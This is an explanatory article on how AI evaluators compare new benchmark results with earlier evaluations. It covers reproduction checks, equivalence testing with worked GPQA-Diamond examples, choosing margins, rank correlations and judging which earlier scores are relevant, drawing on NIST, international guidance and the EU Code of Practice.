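# Comparing AI evaluation results with earlier evaluations and existing knowledge

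## What evaluators compare, and who asks them to

AI evaluators check a new result by comparing it with earlier results and with whatever else they know about the system. If a model's score fits what other teams have measured, the evaluator has some reason to trust it. If it doesn't fit, the model may really be surprising, one of the measurements may have gone wrong, or the teams may have measured slightly different things.

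In 2026, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese language model. CAISI ran the model itself, on cloud hardware, where a wrong setting can make a model perform worse without producing an error message. To check its setup, CAISI also ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which DeepSeek had already published a score, and reproduced DeepSeek's result. The match is decent evidence that CAISI had set the model up properly, at least for short science questions, but it doesn't show that GPQA-Diamond is a good measure of scientific ability.

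### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system tasks and turns its responses, or their effects, into a result. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators use the questions or tasks to measure a construct, which is an ability or behaviour, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can observe directly.

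*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths problems, as its worked example. The construct, which the paper calls the phenomenon, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The tasks are word problems with short answers. The scoring rule is exact match, so the model gets the point only if its answer is the same as the key's.

The evaluation pipeline is the full series of steps from test data to reported score. For a benchmark like GSM8K, the evaluator usually puts each problem into a prompt and picks the model's settings, such as how much randomness to allow and how long the model may reason. The model writes out some working and an answer. A program then searches that text for the final number, compares it with the answer key and averages the points over all the problems. Every step can change the score. For example,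 if the key has 1200 and the model ends with "1,200 dollars", whether it earns the point depends on how the program handles commas and units, not on the model's mathematical reasoning.

Elicitation is the help an evaluator gives to bring out what a model can do, such as prompts, tools and a computing budget. GSM8K's creators knew that arithmetic mistakes could distort a test of reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have preferred the calculation to be built into the benchmark, because otherwise one team will provide a calculator, another won't, and the same model will get different scores.

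The number of choices has grown since then. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on it as an agent (a model that runs in a loop and uses tools by itself) with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. DeepSeek's own figure for the benchmark, in a copy that NVIDIA hosts, is 80.6%. Anyone comparing CAISI's figure with DeepSeek's first has to check whether DeepSeek used a similar agent and budget.

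### Four comparisons

CAISI reproduced a GPQA-Diamond evaluation, meaning that it repeated an evaluation another team had run on the same model. Because the questions and the model stay the same, any gap between the two scores comes mostly from chance or the rest of the pipeline. Reproduction is therefore good at catching setup mistakes, but it can't catch a mistake that both teams share, such as an error in the answer key that makes both scores wrong in the same way.

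An evaluator can instead use a different test of the same construct to check convergent validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which different measures of one thing agree. When researchers tested models on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, performance dropped significantly. Bean and colleagues read the drop as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had entered the models' training data. Reproducing the old scores would not have revealed this. However, a drop could also mean that the new problems are harder, so evaluators have to rule that out.

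Evaluators also compare outcomes among people. A hospital that reads a model's score on medical exam questions probably wants to know whether its doctors would do better work with the model. The exam doesn't measure that, and its questions supply information that doctors would have to get from patients. Evaluators get closer to an answer with human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the status quo, such as an internet search. A model can have a high test score and a low uplift result, or the reverse, without either measurement being wrong.

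A result can also conflict with a trend or with background knowledge, even if nobody has tested that model before. CAISI estimates that the best US models lead the best Chinese ones by about eight months. If a new Chinese model scored far above every American one on a single test, an evaluator should check for leaked answers before announcing a breakthrough. Trends do break, so the evaluator should recheck the result rather than discard it because of the conflict.

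These comparisons differ from checking reliability, which is how consistent a test's results are when it is repeated. An evaluator can measure reliability by running the same questions several times under the same settings and checking how much the score varies. But a search program that misreads "1,200" will misread it every time, so the test will be reliable and still give the wrong number.

Ranking models is also different from checking whether one model's score is right. A leaderboard compares different models on the same test. A scoring error that takes ten points off every model doesn't change the ranking, so it may not matter to a customer choosing between two chatbots, but it could lead a developer to wrongly conclude that a model isn't capable enough to need extra safeguards.

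### What official guidance asks for

The clearest official instruction to compare results comes from *Best Practice*, a guide to the automated evaluation of language models by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The guide is the Network's first of this kind and came out in July 2026 around a meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, who typically neither build the tests they run nor train the models they evaluate.

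The instruction appears in a list of common problems. One is that an evaluator may unknowingly be testing a degraded copy of the model. Whoever runs the model may have stored its internal numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or the software may have a bug or put the prompts in the wrong template. The overall score may not reveal any of this, so the Network tells evaluators to check that early results are "broadly consistent with developer-reported scores or other published evaluations", and to investigate substantial discrepancies.

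This is sensible advice, and CAISI did much the same with DeepSeek. But the Network wants evaluators to run the check on what it calls the exploratory set, which is for trying things out and typically has two to five questions. Suppose a model has a published score of 80% and the check uses five questions. A working copy will get three or fewer right about 26% of the time, while a faulty copy whose true score has fallen to 60% will still get four or five right about 34% of the time. A check that small will catch little besides a model that writes gibberish. The Network also advises evaluators to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones before the full run, and a comparison with a published score starts to be informative in the larger runs.

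Earlier results also matter at the planning stage. The Network says evaluators choosing a benchmark should consider whether others have reported results on it, because those results can help validate the new ones. Evaluators should also compare the benchmark with existing evaluations of similar phenomena when assessing whether it measures the right construct. The Network gives no numerical threshold for "broadly consistent" results or a "substantial" discrepancy. It places the interpretation of results outside the guide's scope, along with human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves agents mostly to other documents, which is unfortunate because agent evaluations have many more settings on which two teams can differ.

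The Network says its guide builds on an American one, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers the work in order, from choosing objectives and benchmarks to running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and hopes for voluntary adoption. It says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". In July the Network was still citing the initial draft.

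NIST has meanwhile started on studies of people. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a comment period on 24 November for the first draft of another document, SP 2400-801, which runs until 22 February. ("SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, a heading in the list of topics on NIST's website.)

The European Union's AI Act sets evaluation requirements for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and a Code of Practice gives those companies a way to show that they comply. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result comes from the model and not from a flaw in the procedure. External validity means that the result also holds in real-world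 conditions, and reproducibility means that another team could get the same result. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three, for both benchmarks and uplift studies.

Those three requirements don't explicitly oblige a company to look up anyone else's score, but in practice the Code pushes companies towards comparison. It is hard to see how a company could demonstrate reproducibility without a second run, or external validity without evidence from outside the test.

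The advice may well be right, but the number of official documents that repeat it is weak evidence for it, because the bodies behind them did not all reach this view separately. In December 2025 CAISI hosted Network members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluation, and NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft. The Network's wording on comparing a benchmark with existing evaluations of similar phenomena matches an item in Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word. One of the institutions behind that paper is the UK AI Security Institute, and the UK belongs to the Network.

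### How often benchmark authors compare

The same paper by Bean and colleagues has the best available count of how many researchers make the comparison. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for some conferences and 2020 to 2024 for others. They cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out all but 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

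Of these 445 papers, 35.2% compared their results with those from other benchmarks of similar phenomena. Merely describing earlier benchmarks in a literature review didn't count. The percentage is based on the 454 entries in the appendix, 160 yes and 294 no. That is nine more entries than papers, but the difference hardly matters here, because 160 out of 445 would be 36%.

How well the reviewers agreed matters more. Bean and colleagues had two people review a random sample of 46 papers, and on this question the pairs gave the same answer only 61% of the time. Two reviewers who each said yes at random to 35% of the papers would agree about 54% of the time. So the reviewers did only a little better than chance at telling which papers make a comparison. The overall share could still be about right if their mistakes cancel out, but it is safer to read it as "a minority, probably about a third".

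The reviewers also noted whether authors who compared results tried to explain the similarities and differences. They recorded 144 who did and 27 who didn't, which adds up to 171, though the other tally has 160 comparisons. Most authors didn't compare results, but between 84% and 90% of those who did also offered an explanation, depending on which total is right.

Few papers compare a benchmark with a more realistic setting. The main text gives the share as 31.2%, but in the appendix only 23 entries, about 5%, make this comparison. In the other 119 entries included in the 31.2%, the reviewer judged the benchmark to be realistic already. That judgement may be fair for the tasks, but nobody checked the scores against results outside the test.

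These findings describe people who build benchmarks and publish them at academic conferences. Government institutes and AI companies that run other people's tests may behave better or worse. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ends in 2024, before any of the official guidance above existed. Still, evaluators now have to work with the scores these papers reported, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An evaluator who gets a score three points lower than one of the other papers reported can't tell from that paper whether the two results disagree or the difference is noise.

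## When two results agree

Two evaluations of the same model rarely produce exactly the same score, so evaluators have to decide how close the scores must be to count as agreeing. That depends on what they need the result for. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) advises researchers who repeat a study to first choose which feature of the earlier result matters to them, such as the direction of an effect, its size, or whether it passes a threshold. They can then judge whether the two results are close enough, given how uncertain each one is.

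### Value, ranking and conclusion

AI evaluators can compare two results by their scores, their rankings of several models, or the conclusions people draw from them. Agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 70% or more on a test of hazardous knowledge, and two evaluators each test models X and Y. The table ignores noise and counts scores within 5 points of each other as the same.

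| First evaluator | Second evaluator | Same value? | Same ranking? | Same conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X 60%, Y 50% | X 50%, Y 40% | No | Yes | Yes |
| X 61%, Y 59% | X 59%, Y 61% | Yes | No | Yes |
| X 71%, Y 60% | X 69%, Y 58% | Yes | Yes | No |

A fault that lowers every model's score by the same number of points produces the result in the first row. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a small test overestimates two models by 5 points each and can still rank them correctly.

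Near-ties produce the second row, and they are common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compressed models with two quantisation methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text for calibration. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. In one of the eight, the methods averaged 74.3% and 73.7% on GSM8K, so anyone comparing values would have called them the same.

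Two models with the same score may not even have answered the same questions correctly. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Many researchers report that two results agree if a test shows no significant difference between them. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

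The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two results agree, because a small test usually misses real differences. Suppose one evaluator gets 16 of 20 questions right (80%) with a model, and another gets 12 of 20 right (60%) with what should be the same model. The difference isn't significant. If that counted as agreement, an evaluator who wanted to agree with a published score would only have to run fewer questions.

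Concluding that there is no difference because a result is non-significant is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference large enough to matter, or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in a social psychology journal that used the words "no effect" and found that almost all had inferred it from a non-significant result.

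Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough for a significance test to detect effects far too small to matter.

Knowing whether both studies found a significant effect is not enough to tell whether their results agree. The National Academies give the example of one study with a p-value of 0.049 and another with 0.051. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.) If replication requires both results to be significant at the 5% level, the second study has failed to replicate the first, even though their results could be nearly identical. A third study with a p-value of 0.03 would count as a success even if its estimate were much further from the first study's than the second's was.

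### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true gap between the two results is at least as large as an equivalence margin. The evaluator fixes this margin beforehand as the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The evaluator can claim agreement only if the data rule out a gap that large or larger.

The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 5 points, the evaluator tries to rule out a true gap of +5 or more, and separately a true gap of −5 or less. For reasonably large samples, the results are equivalent if both of these hold:

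(gap − 5) / SE < −1.645

(gap + 5) / SE > 1.645

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap. Passing both tests is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5. A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 90% of the time. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error on its own side, and the true gap can't be beyond both ends at once.

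Lakens points out that running both a significance test and an equivalence test can give four outcomes. The last column shows how Singh's 1,707 comparisons divide among these outcomes with a margin of 2 points, calculated from the totals in the paper.

| Outcome | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | No | Yes | 110 |
| Different | Yes | No | 379 |
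| Different, but by too little to matter | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Undetermined | No | No | 1,207 |

About 71% of the comparisons are undetermined. For any of these, a developer could truthfully write that compression caused no significant loss, and the reader would learn almost nothing. Singh's collection combines models that people chose to submit to a leaderboard with one vendor's own releases, so it isn't a random sample, but it represents a lot of the evidence that people rely on.

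The third outcome is easy to find in practice, though it sounds contradictory. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to check whether the two languages are equally hard for 12 models. All 12 pass, but four of them also show a significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points.

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a near miss well. The study set an equivalence margin of 5 points beforehand and compared models on 635 pass-or-fail rules. GPT-5.3-chat, with some added components, was equivalent to GPT-5.2. It would have counted as equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only with a margin of 7 points, so the paper reports "near-parity" rather than a match. Each model was run only once, though, so the intervals leave out variation between runs.

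### A worked example

Suppose two evaluators run one model on the same 198 questions, the number in GPQA-Diamond, the benchmark CAISI used to check its setup. The model gets 162 right (81.8%) for the first evaluator and 150 right (75.8%) for the second. The evaluators had agreed beforehand on a margin of 5 percentage points.

If they have only the two totals, they have to treat the runs as independent samples. The standard error of the gap is then

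√(0.818 × 0.182 / 198 + 0.758 × 0.242 / 198) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The gap is 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 14. It isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the results agree, because the interval includes gaps as large as about 14 points.

But the evaluators used the same questions, so they can do better by comparing the runs question by question:

| | Right in second run | Wrong in second run |
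|---|---|---|
| **Right in first run** | 142 | 20 |
| **Wrong in first run** | 8 | 28 |

The 170 questions on which the runs match contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the 20 that only the first run got right and the 8 that only the second did. The standard error is now

√(20 + 8 − 12² / 198) / 198 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points,

and the 95% interval is about 1 to 11. The same gap has become significant.

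Neither interval shows agreement within 5 points. The equivalence test uses the 90% intervals, which are about −1 to 13 points for independent samples and 2 to 10 for paired ones, and both extend well past 5. They don't show a disagreement of more than 5 points either. The paired data make it likely that something differs between the two runs, but the true gap could be 2 points or 10. Averaging the scores to 78.8% would hide both the likely difference and the uncertainty about its size.

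Pairing helps because some questions are harder than others, and a comparison of totals counts that variation as noise. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing for this reason. Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical pairs of models that score around 50%, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

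An evaluator can pair results only if the other team has released results for individual questions, and often it hasn't. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim.

Even if the two evaluators in the example had used identical setups, with about 28 answers still changing at random, they would have had only about a one-in-six chance of passing the 5-point test for agreement. To have an 80% chance, they would need about 485 questions, or three runs each on their 198. Repeated runs work as well as extra questions here because, when the setups are identical, every changed answer is due to chance.

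Evaluators can work this out in advance if they know roughly how often two runs give different results on the same question. According to a table in Singh, showing equivalence within 2 points takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 749 on GPQA, a harder benchmark where compressed models changed fewer answers. These numbers are too low because Singh's formula doesn't fully allow for the need to pass both one-sided tests. It is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when there is no true gap, but the real chance is about 60%. Lakens's formula allows for both tests and raises every count by about 39%, to roughly 3,000 for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA, though the full GPQA has only 448 questions.

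### Are the questions fixed?

The intervals above treat the 198 questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, but an evaluator may care only about these 198. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential questions similar to those.

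The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy changes which kinds of random variation matter. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark could have contained other questions. Both affect generalized accuracy, but only prediction noise affects benchmark accuracy.

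In the example, suppose the model always gives the same answers under each evaluator's settings. If the questions are fixed, chance plays no part, so the gap in benchmark accuracy is exactly 6.1 points and the evaluators disagree by more than their margin. Now suppose instead that the two setups are identical and the model's answers vary. All the changed answers are then prediction noise, and the interval stays at about 1 to 11 points even with the questions fixed. The real situation is probably somewhere between these two cases, and the evaluators can find out where only by repeating their runs.

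Benchmark accuracy is the better target for checking a setup, because the evaluator wants to know whether two pipelines do the same thing with the same questions, whatever those questions represent. It is usually the wrong target for claims about ability. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, with no randomness in their answers. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, but another 100 could easily shift either score by 5 points, so we can't conclude that B is better at questions of that kind.

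NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, states that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also notes that the simplest formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, though running each question several times gives a more precise estimate.

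Keller and colleagues also try a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions. It can also show how much scores vary between questions and how much they vary when a model repeats the same question. In NIST's example, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but they answered each table question more consistently than each logic question. More answers should therefore change by chance when the logic task is rerun, and evaluators shouldn't assume that tasks with the same score are equally noisy.

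Real standard errors may also be larger than any of these formulas give. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Intervals that are too narrow make an equivalence test too easy to pass. Evaluators can check for this by comparing two samples from the same model under the same settings, where the true gap is zero. If the procedure keeps finding differences, the intervals are too narrow.

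### Choosing the margin

The 5-point margin in the example was arbitrary. A useful margin comes from the decision that depends on the comparison. Tomek and colleagues suggest, for instance, asking for the smallest result that would change medical practice. Drug regulators have a standard margin for comparing two versions of a drug. They treat the versions as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of the average drug levels the two versions produce in the blood lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

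AI evaluators have no such standard, but they can often derive a margin from a decision threshold. If a model scored 58% in an earlier evaluation, a new result would have to be 12 points higher to change the decision of the developer who adds safeguards at 70%, so a margin of 10 points is reasonable. If the model scored 68%, the margin has to be below 2 points. At the rate of changed answers in the worked example, an evaluator would need about 3,000 questions to show equivalence within 2 points. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions, so when a model is this close to the threshold, adding the safeguards is probably more sensible than measuring further.

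When the purpose is to check a setup, the margin for agreement should be smaller than the drop in score caused by the mildest fault worth catching. *NOLLI* uses a margin of 10 points, which makes sense there because it matches the tolerance of the benchmark's difficulty levels. That margin would be too wide to detect a compressed copy of a model that has lost 3 points.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has a good chance of detecting. This is better than having no margin, but it makes the standard for agreement depend on the budget. An evaluator who can afford only 50 questions would end up with a very wide margin, so even large differences could count as agreement.

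Evaluators need to set the margin before they see the results, because any two results agree if the margin is wide enough. The paired results in the worked example pass with a margin of 11 points. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, handled a late margin honestly. A reviewer suggested 7 points after the main results were in, and all five comparisons passed. The paper calls the analysis exploratory and states that nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference is negligible.

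Most people who claim equivalence don't set a margin. None of the 16 published claims that Singh examined had a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six quoted a number measured afterwards. Singh then made a related mistake by using the largest loss that each source reported as that source's margin. As a result, the paper reported for ten days that four of the claims relied on too few questions. With the 2-point margin that Singh had registered beforehand, one of the 11 claims that could be assessed relied on too few.

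*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data would pass, which is about 10.4 points in the worked example. This is useful to publish because readers with different decisions to make can compare it with their own margins, though someone still has to decide whether 10.4 points is small.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a company classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The company then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", but the Code doesn't give a number for this margin.

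If a company reads "margin of error" as statistical noise, it can pass more easily by using a smaller benchmark. Suppose the reference model gets 100 of 200 questions right and the new model gets 104. The increase isn't significant, but with unpaired scores the company can't rule out a true increase of about 10 percentage points. The Code tells companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests that uncertainty should count against the company's claim. A sensible reading is that the company should fix a small allowable increase in advance and show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below it. It needs only one of the two one-sided tests, because a lower score on a test of dangerous abilities is no reason for concern here.

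### Comparing rankings

To compare how two evaluations rank the same models, evaluators usually calculate a rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's correlation counts the pairs of models that the two evaluations put in opposite orders:

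τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Suppose one evaluation ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models have moved by one place, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs of models have switched order, so Kendall's correlation is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A Spearman figure from one paper is therefore not comparable with a Kendall figure from another. Kendall's is easier to interpret, since 0.6 always means that 80% of the pairs are in the same order.

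With few models, either figure is very uncertain. A standard way to approximate a 95% interval is to transform the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models, and then transform the ends of the interval back. For a correlation of 0.6 across ten models, the interval is roughly −0.05 to 0.89, so the two evaluations might rank models almost identically or be unrelated. With 50 models, it would be about 0.39 to 0.75. The method is designed for ordinary correlations and gives slightly too narrow an interval for Spearman's. It also assumes that the models are unrelated, so ten models from two families provide less evidence than ten from different developers.

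A high correlation can also hide unreliable comparisons between similar models. Yauney and colleagues used published results for hundreds of models to compare full benchmarks with tiny subsets of their questions. They counted a subset as reliable for a given gap in scores if it ordered models that far apart correctly at least 80% of the time. With one method of choosing ten questions, Kendall's correlation with the full benchmark was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and only 0.43 on GPQA. Yet on both benchmarks, the ten questions were reliable only for models at least 6 points apart. Much of the difference in correlation is probably due to the spread of scores, since models that are far apart are easier to rank, and scores ranged from 25 to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21 to 45% on GPQA.

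People choosing a model usually compare models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27 and 40% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With 25 questions, 51% of the pairs were too close for any of the methods to order reliably. Evaluators checking whether two rankings agree should therefore report how often they agree on pairs of models with similar scores, alongside the overall correlation.

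Noise within each evaluation also lowers the correlation between them. Here reliability means the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects real differences between the models. Evaluators can estimate it by splitting a benchmark in half and checking how well the halves agree, with a correction for their shorter length. If two benchmarks have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the standard attenuation formula is

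observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the evaluator should expect to observe a correlation of 0.9 × √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.67. With those reliabilities, even benchmarks that measured exactly the same ability would show a correlation of only about 0.75. An observed 0.67 could therefore mean that the benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, although someone who expected a figure close to 1 would probably conclude that they measure different things.

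Evaluators can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but dividing by 0.75 also widens the interval. The 0.6 across ten models would become 0.8, with an interval from about −0.06 to more than 1, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula and the interval both come from ordinary correlations and are only approximate for ranks. The formula also assumes that the two benchmarks' errors are unrelated. If the same leaked questions raise a model's score on both, the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low.

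## Which earlier results are relevant

An evaluator checking a new score often has several earlier scores to compare it with, and the choice can determine whether they agree. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found scores from three organisations for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. An evaluator who measured 86% and another who measured 98% could both truthfully report that their result agrees with a published score.

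Evaluators therefore need a reason for preferring one earlier result to another. An earlier result is relevant to the extent that it changes what an evaluator should expect the new result to show. A rough way to put a number on this is to ask what range of new scores the earlier result leaves plausible. If the earlier score is S, the new one should fall about 95% of the time within

S ± 1.96 × √(a² + b² + d²).

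Here a and b are the standard errors of the two scores, and d is how much the true score typically shifts, up or down, because of differences between the evaluations, such as a newer model or a larger budget.

In the worked example with 198 questions, about 28 answers change at random between runs, so each run has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If an earlier run of the same model with the same settings scored 80%, d is zero and the new score should be between about 75 and 85%. If the earlier run used a different version of the model, and versions typically differ by 10 points, the range is about 60 to 100%. An evaluator who would have guessed 50 to 100% without the earlier result learns very little from it.

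There are no published values for d, so evaluators have to estimate it from how much similar differences have mattered before. The estimate will be crude, but writing it down lets readers challenge it.

An earlier result's relevance is separate from its quality. If a benchmark's answer key contains errors, its scores are poor measures of ability, but an earlier score is still the best guide to the result of a rerun with the same key. A very careful study of legal reasoning is almost no help in predicting how a model will score on a virology test.

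A result from a popular benchmark may not be relevant to the comparison. A popular coding benchmark, for example, is a bad guide to how well a model knows Korean tax law. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects for audit the benchmarks that appear in at least two of five recent release reports from AI developers. It assumes that a benchmark is important evidence of capability if several developers chose it independently. This is a sensible way to decide what to audit, since many people rely on those benchmarks, but the choices are probably not independent because developers have an obvious reason to report whatever their rivals report.

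### Judging relevance

Seven features of an earlier result affect how relevant it is.

| Feature | What to check |
|---|---|
| Model version | Was it the same release of the model, with the same safeguards? |
| Construct | Did the test measure the same ability or behaviour? |
| Test items | Did the evaluator use every question, and has anyone revised them since? |
| Elicitation | Which prompts, tools and budget did the model have? |
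| Scoring | What answer format did the test use, and what counted as correct? |
| Date | Could the provider have changed the model since, or the answers have leaked? |
| Documentation | Is there enough detail to answer the other questions? |

How much each feature matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. An evaluator who is checking a setup wants an earlier result with the same model, questions and scoring, but different questions are an advantage when the evaluator is making a claim about ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who compare models to always score the outputs in the same way, but it allows more flexibility in how the models produce them. For example, each model may need its own prompt if the aim is to find out what it can do at its best.

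A model's name doesn't reliably show which version was tested. Ghosh and colleagues' database lists a result for the 20 November 2024 release of GPT-4o under "GPT-4o", the same name it uses for other releases. The date is in a separate field, which an evaluator searching by name also has to check.

A poorly documented earlier score can still be correct, but d is larger because the evaluator has to allow for every setting the other team might plausibly have used.

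### Some hard cases

The closest available result is often the previous model's score on the same benchmark. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a case where comparing against that score was misleading. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a recommended format in which the model must select all the correct answers. In that harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

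o1 and o3 got the same score in the easier format, even though o3 was probably better at virology. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI gave no confidence intervals for this test, so we also can't rule out that chance hid an improvement. It also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The format matters even more if the two scores come from different sources. Comparing SecureBio's 44% for o3 with OpenAI's 59% for o1 would make o3 look much worse than the older model.

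A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the high-scoring models. Earlier results on it are then of little help in deciding which of two strong models is better, but they can be very useful for checking a setup. If every comparable model scores above 95%, d is small, and a score of 80% almost certainly means something has gone wrong. The check will miss faults that only affect harder problems, such as a length limit that answers to easy questions never reach.

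A developer's own score with undisclosed settings is also relevant, because it usually comes from the right model and the right questions. But developers have an incentive to choose settings that suit their model, and *GardenBench* (2026), which presents a small benchmark for daily use, notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on certain benchmarks. An evaluator should therefore expect a similar or somewhat lower score. A much higher score is more surprising, and the evaluator should check for a larger budget, a lenient grader or leaked answers.

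For predicting a score, a well-documented test of a related construct is usually worse evidence than a developer's unexplained number. If two tests have a correlation of 0.6 across models, knowing a model's score on one reduces the typical error in predicting its score on the other by only 20%, because the error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is 56%. Better documentation doesn't change these figures. Even a change of format can weaken the correlation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended questions.

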